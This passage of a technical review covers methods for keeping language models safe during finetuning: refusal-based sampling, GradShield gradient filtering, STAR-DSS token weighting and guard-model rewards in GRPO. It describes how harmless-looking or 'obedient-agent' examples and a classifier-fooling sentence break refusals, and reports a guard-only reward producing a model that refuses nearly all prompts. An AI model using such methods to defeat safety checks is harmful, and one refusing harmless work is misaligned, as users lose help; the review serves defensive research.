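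For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of harmful responses fell from 35% to 9% on HarmBench and from 38% to 7% on a set of jailbreaks. The model refused only 1.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose slightly. An older method that attaches ready-made refusals with a fixed line of reasoning raised the same model's refusal rate on harmless prompts to 38%.

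Lee and colleagues also tested filtering alone, drawing five answers per prompt without the refusal instruction and keeping a prompt only if Llama Guard rated all five safe. This did not reduce the Qwen3 model's average failure rate over four tests (three of harmfulness and one of over-refusal), which was 21.3% after training, compared with 19.6% before it and 4.5% with the full method. If each answer passes with probability α, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵, which is 59% when α is 0.9 and 3% when α is 0.5. The kept prompts are mostly those the model already handled well, so it has little left to learn from them.

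The comparison shows that the instruction accounts for most of the gains, but not how much the classifier contributes. Llama Guard 3 also graded the harmfulness tests. If it misclassifies some harmful answers as safe because they contain refusal wording, such answers could enter the training data and later count as successes in the tests. The gains are large enough that this probably doesn't explain all of them, but a different grader would have given stronger evidence. The method also assumes that the model has already had safety training and can refuse when told to. Lee and colleagues warn that this may not hold for a base model.

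### Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

All these methods depend on the classifier flagging the right examples. As *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, detectors can remove openly harmful examples but usually miss harmless ones that weaken refusals.

A small part of the data may cause most of the damage. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues selected 100 harmless-looking examples whose effect on the model's weights most resembled that of harmful examples. Finetuning on them raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% after finetuning on 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

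To find such examples, a trainer has to measure how each one affects the model. GradShield does this by comparing two gradients for each training example. A gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how much a quantity changes when that weight increases slightly.

The first is the gradient of the training loss L on the example. Finetuning moves the weights against this gradient, by an amount set by the learning rate η. The second is the gradient of a simple measure of safety, S, which is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the model's answer to a harmful prompt. Safety-aligned models tend to begin refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and models that have lost their refusals tend to begin with "Sure". One small training step on example x then changes S by approximately

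ΔS = −η (∇L(x) · ∇S)

The dot product in brackets is the example's harmfulness score. To compute it, GradShield multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In a model with only two weights, gradients of (2, −1) and (3, 1) would give 2·3 + (−1)·1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on this example would lower S by 0.05, which brings the model closer to answering "Sure". (In practice the calculation uses the loss gradient after the training algorithm has adjusted it.)

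Hu and colleagues prove that, for a small learning rate, a version of this score averaged over training approximates how much safer the model would be if it had trained without the example. To save time, they compute the score only on the original model and with a single harmful prompt. Scores from one prompt correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others, so the choice of prompt makes little difference.

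GradShield first finetunes on all the data and tests the result for safety. If the model passes, GradShield removes nothing. If the model fails, GradShield fits one or two bell curves to the scores, whichever describes them better. With one curve, it removes every example that scores more than two standard deviations above the mean. With two, it places the cut-off between them. It then finetunes the original model on the remaining data, repeats the safety test, and adjusts the cut-off if necessary.

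### GradShield against content filters

Hu and colleagues compared this score with two content filters, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool. They mixed dialogue summaries with 100 examples from one of three sources. One contains blunt harmful questions and answers, another contains toxic conversations from red-teaming, and the third contains the "absolutely obedient agent" type of example that Qi and colleagues devised. These are the percentages of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse afterwards:

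| Defence | Blunt harmful pairs | Red-team conversations | Obedient-agent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no finetuning | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard filter | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| 100 refusals added | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Llama Guard was nearly as good as GradShield on blunt harmful pairs but far worse on the obedient-agent examples. The obedient-agent results are averages over five runs, and Llama Guard's varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 25 points) that its advantage over no defence is uncertain. Added refusals hardly helped against blunt harmful pairs but worked well against the obedient-agent examples. A trainer who uses a classifier and also adds refusals might therefore cover most of both cases without computing any gradients. The experiment didn't test that combination,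 although the PureBad results also suggest it could work.

The percentages come from a search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so an answer that apologises and then complies would count as a refusal. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and its average ratings for GradShield were between 1.0 and 1.2, which suggests that few such answers were miscounted as refusals.

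GradShield takes more compute than a content filter. Scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass of finetuning, or a quarter of the training time for a job with four passes, and each change of cut-off requires another finetuning run. It also worked poorly when most of the data was harmful. With 90% harmful examples, the model still complied with 25% of harmful requests after two rounds of filtering.

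Its main limitation is that it needs a safety-aligned model. When Hu and colleagues computed the scores on models that had already trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated good examples from bad ones, and models finetuned on the filtered data became harmful. A base model would probably have the same problem, because it has no established refusal behavior to measure with the gradient. Llama Guard can filter data for a base model, but it will miss harmless-looking examples.

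### How far better filtering can go

Reddy and colleagues applied a gradient method that needs less compute to Tulu 3, a public finetuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They compressed each gradient, used only the last four blocks of the model's layers, and scored the whole dataset in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. Training on the remaining examples reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak by up to 22%, and the models kept most of their abilities. The method beat a filter in which a language model judged each example's content. The removed data included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks, whose content gives no reason to remove them.

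*DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift a model's internal activations towards compliance. Models finetuned on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were safer than the originals. Both studies suggest that choosing the right harmless examples can prevent much of the damage to safety.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, disagree that removing suspicious examples is enough, because even the least suspicious ones can break a model's refusals. They finetuned safety-aligned models on 100 harmless examples, chosen either at random or for having gradients that conflict most or least with safety. All three choices broke the models' refusals to a comparable degree. Across their experiments, models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with as many as 85.7% after finetuning.

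Their explanation is that the model still recognizes harmful requests after finetuning, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They measured how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's refusals. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11-fold after finetuning on 100 harmless examples, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. The explanation fits Tian and colleagues' finding that damaged models retain the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

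The results may differ because the experiments used different models. Guo and colleagues trained some of their models to refuse with a dataset called Align-10k, presumably 10,000 examples, and such models may be more fragile than the ones that Meta and Alibaba release. In the GradShield experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on about 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries after filtering and remained as safe as before. Some harmless data is therefore safe to use with some models, but a trainer can find out whether a particular combination is safe only by testing the finetuned model.

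Guo and colleagues also found that a few safety examples restore the lost refusals, so both sides agree on this remedy. Even adding a fixed refusal-style opening to the answer, with no further training, halved the rate of compliance. Including refusals in the training data therefore helps whether the damage comes from a few bad examples or from all of them.

### What providers say about screening

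Microsoft's Azure service has the most explicit policy among the providers discussed here. It is stricter than rejection sampling in one way, because it can reject the whole job instead of dropping the flagged pairs. But instructions for committing fraud don't clearly belong to any of its four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm).

A trainer can also use tools from OpenAI and Google for the same purpose, although both companies intend them mainly for live traffic. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what was available in May 2026. OpenAI had a free moderation service that checked text and images for categories including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but it did not publish the model's weights or cut-offs. Google suggested using Gemini as a moderation classifier, which developers had to call themselves and pay for per use. OpenAI's broader safety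 advice included moderation and human review, but its platform did not enforce that advice.

These tools screen for harmful content, so they share the weakness of the content filters in the GradShield experiment. In that experiment, OpenAI's moderation tool let through enough openly harmful pairs that the finetuned model complied with 75% of harmful requests. Azure's safety test of the finetuned model is better suited to harmless-looking data, because it can block deployment regardless of what caused the damage. A customer whose model fails the test still has to work out which examples to remove or how many refusals to add.

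## Weighting each part of a response by its safety score

A filter keeps or discards each example as a whole, even when a response is partly useful and partly harmful. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* describes STAR-DSS, a method that uses the same classifiers to score a response repeatedly as it grows. Each score determines how much the model learns from the piece just added. Where the score is low, training instead keeps the model close to the safety-aligned model it started from. The paper, from Georgia Tech, IBM Research and Meta, appeared at NeurIPS 2025. IBM and Meta also make the classifiers it uses.

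### The STAR score

STAR stands for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response. To compute the score, a program cuts the response into chunks, five tokens long in the main experiments. It gives the classifier the prompt and the first chunk and records p(safe). Then it adds the second chunk and runs the classifier again, and so on to the end. Each chunk's score describes all the text up to that point, not the chunk alone.

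To illustrate this, the researchers wrote a response to a request for a script that exploits a database. The response refuses, then offers a script for robbing a bank, then refuses again. Llama Guard 3's score is high during the first refusal, drops sharply at the script and rises again at the end, and a filter would use only that final score.

The last rise in the safety score is the familiar error caused by refusal wording, since the response still contains the script. If the score were used to filter examples, that error could let the whole example into the training data. When the score is used to weight each part, the error affects the weight of the closing words, while the script keeps the low score it received earlier.

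### The loss, with an example

STAR-DSS combines the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a KL penalty:

L = Σₖ Σₜ [ sₖ · CEₜ + (1 − sₖ) · λ · KLₜ ]

The outer sum runs over chunks and the inner sum over the tokens in chunk k. Chunk k has STAR score sₖ, and CEₜ is the ordinary loss on token t. KLₜ is the KL divergence on the same token from the reference model, which is the frozen, safety-aligned original. The constant λ sets the strength of the KL penalty and is 0.5 in the main experiments.

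Suppose a response has a safe chunk with a score of 0.9 and an unsafe chunk with a score of 0.1. For each chunk, the ordinary loss totals 4.0 and the KL divergence totals 1.0.

| | Safe chunk | Unsafe chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss × score | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| KL × (1 − score) × 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Total | 3.65 | 0.85 |

The model learns the safe chunk almost as it would in ordinary finetuning. In the unsafe chunk, the pull towards the customer's text is a ninth as strong as in the safe chunk, and the pull towards the reference model is nine times as strong.

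The model still learns a little from the unsafe chunk. If the reference model gives a single harmful token a probability of 1%, and training can set the token's probability freely, the loss is lowest when that probability is about 2% for a score of 0.01, 9.5% for 0.1, 45% for 0.5 and almost 100% for 0.9. So a classifier with extreme scores protects the model strongly when it is right, but barely protects it when it wrongly scores a harmful chunk as safe.

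The penalty preserves refusals mainly at the start of a response. After a harmful prompt, the reference model gives most of its probability to the opening of a refusal, and the penalty keeps the trained model doing the same. Further into a harmful answer, matching the reference model no longer reliably keeps the response safe. When the researchers started the answers to AdvBench prompts with phrases such as "Sure, here is", the original Llama model completed only 13% of them safely, compared with 44% for a model trained with STAR-DSS and some added refusals.

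### Results with harmful and mixed data

The main experiments used the same small Llama model and tests as the filtering experiments, with the smaller Granite Guardian as the classifier. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Training data | Test | Ordinary finetuning | Filtering | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely harmful | AdvBench | 3.27 | 79.23 | 89.42 |
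| | HEx-PHI | 4.85 | 56.36 | 72.12 |
| GSM8K, 5% harmful | AdvBench | 4.23 | 55.19 | 95.00 |
| | HEx-PHI | 5.15 | 41.82 | 85.45 |
| | GSM8K | 32.98 | 34.65 | 36.39 |
| GSM8K, harmful and refusals (9:1:1) | AdvBench | 89.50 | 94.23 | 97.50 |
| | HEx-PHI | 73.94 | 83.33 | 86.06 |
| | GSM8K | 34.95 | 35.56 | 35.10 |

When all the finetuning data was harmful, STAR-DSS left the model nearly as safe as the original, which scored 90.19 on AdvBench and 75.45 on HEx-PHI. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 47.54% before finetuning to 47.34%. The paper's headline improvement of 20.41% over filtering matches the average of the relative gains on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. In percentage points, those gains are 10 and 16.

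A provider could match the original model's scores on this test by not training at all, though. The mixture with 5% harmful data is more informative because it also gives the model mathematics to learn. On that mixture, STAR-DSS beat filtering by 40 points on AdvBench and did at least as well on the mathematics. The classifier gives GSM8K answers a score near 1 throughout, so the model learns from them almost normally.

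The gap is probably large because STAR-DSS keeps the harmful prompts and, on each one, penalises the model for departing from the reference model's refusal. This turns the customer's harmful examples into a source of refusal signals. The gap shrinks to about 3 points when the training data already contains refusals, and it almost vanishes when refusals are added to entirely harmful uploads (99.62 against 99.23 on AdvBench). The method is therefore most useful to a provider that doesn't have a set of refusals.

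STAR-DSS also withstood an attack that ended every harmful response with the sentence that had misled Granite Guardian. It scored 84.62 on AdvBench, compared with 14.81 for filtering. The classifier scores earlier chunks before it reads the closing sentence, so that sentence can't change their scores. When each harmful response began with a refusal instead, STAR-DSS scored 91.92. Deep Token, an earlier method whose fixed penalty is strongest on the first few tokens, fell to 0.96 under the same attack.

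Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.65 on AdvBench before finetuning and 86.15 after STAR-DSS training on only harmful examples. The loss pulls the model either towards the harmful text or towards the original model, so there is no obvious reason for it to end up safer than the original. The finetuned model may refuse more requests of every kind, which multiple-choice tests would not show.

### What happens with a weaker classifier

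*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* reports that with a less accurate classifier, STAR-DSS loses only 3.84 points on AdvBench while filtering loses 22.88, but the two figures come from different changes of classifier. The filtering loss came from replacing Granite Guardian with the less accurate Llama Guard 3. The STAR-DSS loss came from replacing the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian with the 8-billion-parameter version, which misses the same share of harmful examples.

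The direct comparison favours STAR-DSS even more:

| Classifier | Harmful examples missed | AdvBench, STAR-DSS | HEx-PHI, STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 3% | 89.42 | 72.12 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 3% | 85.58 | 72.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 15% | 87.88 | 69.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 18% | 90.19 | 75.45 |

With the larger Llama Guard 3, STAR-DSS matched the untouched model exactly on both tests. But these figures don't support the paper's statement that safety tracks the classifier's miss rate, because the classifier that missed the most gave the best result. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the 3.84-point drop amounts to 20 answers, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

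Repeated scoring is a likely reason for Llama Guard's good result. A classifier that labels a complete response safe may still have given it low safety scores partway through. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated scoring by running classifiers after every sentence. Llama Guard 3 flagged 51% of harmful BeaverTails responses after the first sentence and 79% at some point within the first six. Feng and colleagues had found that it caught 53% of such responses when it judged them whole.

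### Judging text that isn't finished

Llama Guard and Granite Guardian were trained on complete responses, and scoring a response repeatedly also gives them more chances to raise a false alarm. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 10% of safe BeaverTails responses at some point, and 59% of safe responses in the researchers' own collection, which includes written reasoning. Llama Guard 4 flagged 27% of the safe responses in that collection but caught only 25% of the harmful ones by the end of the first sentence.

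*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes two errors specific to unfinished text. A classifier can flag a response that would have stayed safe, or flag a harmful one only after the harm has appeared. In STAR-DSS, flagging too early weakens learning from a few useful tokens, which is less harmful than losing the whole example. Flagging too late does more damage, because the model has already learned the opening of the harmful answer at nearly full weight, and the opening is where a model either refuses or complies.

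According to *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, the STAR score estimates how likely the response is to continue safely. This requires predicting text not yet written, whereas Llama Guard was trained to judge the text it is given. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two tasks in *Predict, Don't React*. If an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must", a classifier that looks for harm in the existing text might label it safe, while one that predicts the continuation should give it a high risk.

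Kavumba and colleagues trained classifiers to make such predictions. For each partial response, they had four language models write four continuations each, scored all 16 with Qwen3Guard, and used the average score as the training target. In a streaming test, their largest classifier missed 4.9% of harmful responses, while Qwen3Guard's streaming version missed 7.9%. One minus the classifier's risk estimate could serve as the safety score in the STAR-DSS loss, and it would match the STAR-DSS paper's interpretation of that score better than Llama Guard's probability does.

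The full response is also available before finetuning starts, whereas a chatbot's live monitor has only the text generated so far. If the harm begins in the fourth chunk, a program could lower the weight of the first three before training. The STAR-DSS loss doesn't do this, because it scores each chunk using only the text up to that chunk.

### Independent tests

Researchers developing competing defences have tested STAR-DSS on larger models. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 to count harmful answers, and *Surgery* used a classifier from the BeaverTails project. Because the classifiers differ, the harm figures are comparable only within each study. In every row below, 10% of the training data was harmful. SST2 is a set of film reviews that the model must label as positive or negative.

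| Study | Model and task | Harmful answers, ordinary finetuning | Harmful answers, STAR-DSS | Accuracy, ordinary finetuning | Accuracy, STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, SST2 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 92.4 | 85.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 12.3 | 1.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| | Mistral 7B, SST2 | 49.4 | 7.4 | 95.2 | 60.8 |
| *Surgery* | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 27.6 | 16.8 | 64.7 | 57.1 |
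| | Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 27.3 | 10.0 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B, GSM8K | 27.3 | 20.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |

STAR-DSS reduced harmful answers in all six cases, but by very different amounts. It also lowered accuracy in three of them, which conflicts with the original finding that it improved safety without reducing task performance. On the film reviews, Llama 3.1 was 70.6% accurate before any finetuning, so STAR-DSS kept about 70% of the improvement from ordinary training.

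Even when the training data contained nothing harmful, accuracy was 84.8% instead of 92.4% for the film reviews, and 59.8% instead of 67.2% for Llama 3 on mathematics. If the classifier had scored all of this data near 1, STAR-DSS would have behaved almost like ordinary finetuning, so either some harmless examples received much lower scores or these versions of the method differed from the original. A film review can contain violent or abusive language, and its one-word label fits in a single chunk, so one low score would weaken all the training on that example. A provider can check for low scores on harmless examples by scoring a sample of clean data before training, which takes little compute.

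### What the theorem guarantees

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* also offers a mathematical guarantee:

Harm(finetuned) ≤ Harm(reference) + √(2ε) + δ

Harm is the probability that a model's response to a randomly chosen prompt is harmful. The term ε is the KL divergence between the two models over whole responses, averaged over prompts. The last term, δ, is the classifier's worst-case miss rate on harmful chunks of the chosen length.

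The guarantee holds without δ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how much two distributions P and Q can disagree about any event E:

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

Let P be the finetuned model's distribution over responses to a prompt, Q the reference model's, and E the event that the response is harmful. Averaging over prompts gives

Harm(finetuned) ≤ Harm(reference) + √(ε/2)

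(The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.) This step doesn't use a classifier, chunks or a special loss, so it applies to any two models, however they were trained. The paper proves the result as a lemma, with √(2ε) in place of the smaller √(ε/2). Its main proof then divides harmful responses into those the classifier flags and those it misses, and adds δ for the misses, even though the lemma already covers both groups.

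Adding δ weakens the guarantee, possibly enough to make it useless. The paper defines δ as the highest probability of a miss over all harmful chunks. A classifier whose score comes directly from its logits gives the same text the same score every time, so it either always misses a given chunk or never does. If it misses even one harmful chunk, δ is 1, and the guarantee only limits a probability to 1 or more, which is true of any probability.

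Even without δ, the guarantee is useful only for very small changes. The term √(2ε) already reaches 1 at ε = 0.5, or at ε = 2 with the smaller constant. The divergence adds up over the whole response, and the first token alone can contribute about 0.5. This happens if the reference model begins with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the finetuned model begins with each half the time.

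The training loss also doesn't directly keep ε small, because it measures divergence along the customer's responses, while ε concerns responses the finetuned model would write itself. Another lemma is meant to connect the two by dividing the average loss by λ times the smallest value of 1 − s. One chunk with a score of 0.99 makes that divisor 0.005, so an average loss of 1 guarantees only that ε is at most 200. A trainer could estimate ε by sampling the finetuned model's answers to harmful prompts, but grading those answers for harm would measure the model's safety directly.

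The experiments also show that a stronger penalty doesn't always make the model safer. In the mixture with 5% harmful data, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the AdvBench score from 95 to 82, below the original model's 90. The evidence for STAR-DSS therefore comes from its test results.

### Compute cost and chunk size

With five-token chunks, the classifier processes a 200-token response 40 times, starting with the first five tokens and adding five more each time. It processes 4,100 response tokens in total, plus the prompt 40 times, whereas a filter processes the response once. The program can save the scores and reuse them in every pass over the data.

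On a machine with eight A40 GPUs, the smaller Granite Guardian scored 100 GSM8K examples in 0.25 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 examples would take about 25 minutes. Using one-token chunks would increase this to two hours, and the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian would take a little over an hour with five-token chunks. A streaming classifier such as Qwen3Guard-Stream would avoid most of the repeated scoring.

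Training takes more time and memory because the reference model must also process every example. In the *Surgery* experiments, STAR-DSS took 0.27 hours and used 122 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 0.19 hours and 97 gigabytes for ordinary finetuning.

Smaller chunks let the score follow the text more closely. The researchers tested this on harmful responses with the misleading final sentence, with λ set to 1. The HEx-PHI score fell steadily from 73.6 with one-token chunks to 70.6 with five and 65.2 with fifteen. The AdvBench score fell less regularly, from 86.9 with one-token chunks to 82.9 with five, 84.2 with ten and 81.5 with fifteen. Five tokens is a reasonable compromise, since scoring takes about a fifth as long as with one-token chunks and the safety scores drop by 3 or 4 points.

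### Token-level methods from 2026

A later paper, *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), also treats tokens differently but finds the risky ones without a safety classifier. It uses two reference models, one with its safety deliberately degraded and one suited to the customer's task. It measures each token's risk by the difference between the two models' losses and drops the riskiest tokens from training. A second version repeatedly improves the degraded model to identify harmful tokens more accurately.

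*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to a selected set of words tied to safe behavior, with more weight on the most important ones. STAR-DSS instead compares the two models' probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, including words unrelated to refusing. Limiting the penalty to selected words leaves the model freer to learn the rest of the customer's vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues repair the model after finetuning instead of weighting parts of responses during it. They add a small set of parameters to two layers, train them on 100 harmful prompts with safe responses, and switch them on only for prompts that resemble known harmful ones. On average across mixtures with up to 20% harmful data, their Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers 0.08% of the time and labelled 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 1.52% and 85.5% for STAR-DSS. Unlike STAR-DSS,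 however, their method requires those 100 safe responses.

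## Rewarding refusals in reinforcement learning

Filtering and STAR-DSS both train a model on text that already exists. Reinforcement learning instead uses the model's own answers and makes those with a high score, or reward, more likely. A safety classifier can supply the reward, for example 1 for an answer it labels safe and 0 for any other. Nobody has to write example refusals. When the model happens to refuse a harmful request, the refusal gets a higher reward than compliance would have, so training makes such refusals more likely.

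### How GRPO turns labels into training

Much recent work uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, often eight, and the classifier scores them all. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the formula:

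Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a request for bomb-making instructions, and the classifier labels two of them safe (reward 1) and six unsafe (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each safe answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each unsafe one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two safe answers and lowers the probability of those in the other six.

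Rare outcomes get the advantages with the largest magnitude. If only one answer in eight is safe, its advantage is +2.65 and the others each get −0.38. If seven are safe, they each get +0.38 and the unsafe answer gets −2.65, so training mainly pushes the model away from the unsafe answer.

GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Once a token in a good answer has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the answer, the objective stops rewarding further increases. Trainers often add a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model. GRPO takes the limit on updates from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory.

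Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions, an "unsafe" label makes both the refusal and the instructions less likely. STAR-DSS can weight the two parts differently.

### Groups with no safe answer

If all eight answers are unsafe, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the model learns nothing from the classifier's labels. Eight safe answers also give advantages of 0, but they need no correction.

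Let p be the chance that a single answer is safe, and G the number of answers. The chance that a group contains both kinds is

P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers, P is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1, and 8% when p is 0.01. Sampling 64 answers raises the last figure to 47% but takes eight times as much compute. When p is zero, sampling more answers doesn't help, because the model never produces a refusal for the classifier to reward.

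This problem occurs even in models that have had some safety training. When Chen and colleagues applied GRPO with yes-or-no safety rewards to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups. On difficult prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed high while the answers became more varied.

They trace the variety to the entropy bonus, an optional term that rewards a model for spreading its probability over many answers. When all advantages are zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act on the model. Among the unsafe answers within its reach, the model then does best by raising the reference model's probabilities to the power α and rescaling them to sum to one. Here α is the KL coefficient divided by the sum of the KL and entropy coefficients. The two coefficients were equal in the main experiments, so α was 0.5. Two harmful answers with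 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would then move to 0.67 and 0.33, and the model would be no closer to refusing.

Using the classifier's probability instead of its label would break the ties, but if all eight answers were harmful, it would only give the highest reward to the one scored least harmful.

### Qwen3-4B-SafeRL and the guard-only reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard as the reward. Qwen3-4B is an instruction-tuned chat model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first ("thinking mode"). The prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a collection that includes both blunt and disguised requests.

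Before training, Qwen's researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 prompts for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers. This saves compute because the dropped prompts would probably have given no signal at first, but it also removes the prompts where the model most needed to learn to refuse. The training algorithm was GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits each update using the probability of the whole answer instead of each token's.

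The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. A "controversial" label counted as 0. A second version, the hybrid reward, also took helpfulness and refusals into account. The researchers tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, with two judges of safety, WildGuard and the much larger chat model Qwen3-235B. All figures are percentages:

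| Mode and reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
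| Thinking, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model was almost perfectly safe because it refused almost everything. The researchers don't specify whether its 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts or only the harmless ones. If it covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

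The guard-only reward made this outcome likely, because a refusal is the surest way to get a "safe" label and the reward never penalised unhelpful answers. The training set also had no harmless prompts on which refusing could have lowered the model's reward.

The change barely affected scores on ordinary benchmarks. Scores on AIME25 (competition mathematics) rose slightly, presumably because mathematics problems don't resemble the prompts the model had learned to refuse. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chat requests, fell by one to two points. A trainer who checked only these scores could have released a model that refused most harmless prompts like those in WildJailbreak.

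### The hybrid reward

The hybrid reward starts from a helpfulness score H, which comes from a separate reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2, and puts a ceiling on it for bad outcomes:

- r = min(−10, H) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, H) if the answer is a refusal
- r = H otherwise

Qwen3Guard decides whether an answer is unsafe and whether it is a refusal. However helpful a harmful answer is, its reward can't exceed −10.

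The effect of a refusal's reward changes during training. Suppose a group has four harmful answers at −10, three refusals at −5, and one safe and useful answer at +2. GRPO's formula gives advantages of −0.84 for the harmful answers, +0.41 for the refusals and +2.16 for the useful answer, so training favours refusals at this stage. Later, a group might have seven refusals and one safe, useful answer. The refusals then have an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages them.

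All the training prompts were harmful, so every refusal this formula penalised was of a harmful request. The reward trains the model to respond safely in some other way, such as by explaining a danger. The test results fit this. When answering directly, the hybrid model refused only about 117 of the 2,210 test prompts, if the refusal rate covers all of them, yet WildGuard rated 98.1% of its answers safe. To train plain refusals of harmful requests, a trainer would have to apply the −5 ceiling only to harmless prompts and include some in the training set.

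Performance on other tasks was mixed. The Arena-Hard win rate rose in both modes, as expected from a reward that includes helpfulness. In thinking mode, however, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, and the AIME25 score fell by about two points.

### How independent the judges were

The rise in safety from about 60% to over 97% is based on WildGuard's ratings. The hybrid model scored only 86.5% for direct answers and 83.4% in thinking mode when rated by Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B's ratings were stricter before training too, but they also showed a smaller proportional drop in unsafe answers. For direct answers, the unsafe share fell by 95% in WildGuard's ratings (from 35.3% to 1.9%) and by 74% in Qwen3-235B's (from 52.5% to 13.5%).

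Qwen3-235B was the stricter judge, although one would expect it to be more lenient because an earlier model from the same line helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Its lower figure is therefore hard to dismiss. Some of the gap may come from harmful responses that the classifier missed during training. The researchers' graphs of safety during training are weaker evidence because the Qwen3Guard model that gave the rewards also scored safety.

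*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) relies even more heavily on a single judge. Qwen3-32B first filters the training data, then grades each answer to a safety prompt on a five-point scale that combines safety and helpfulness. A mistake it makes consistently could therefore affect both stages.

### Earlier ways to balance safety and helpfulness

The idea of scoring the two goals separately is older than Qwen3Guard. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, each trained on preference labels. The aim was to maximise the average R while keeping the average C below a limit d. In practice, this means maximising the average of

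R − λ(C − d)

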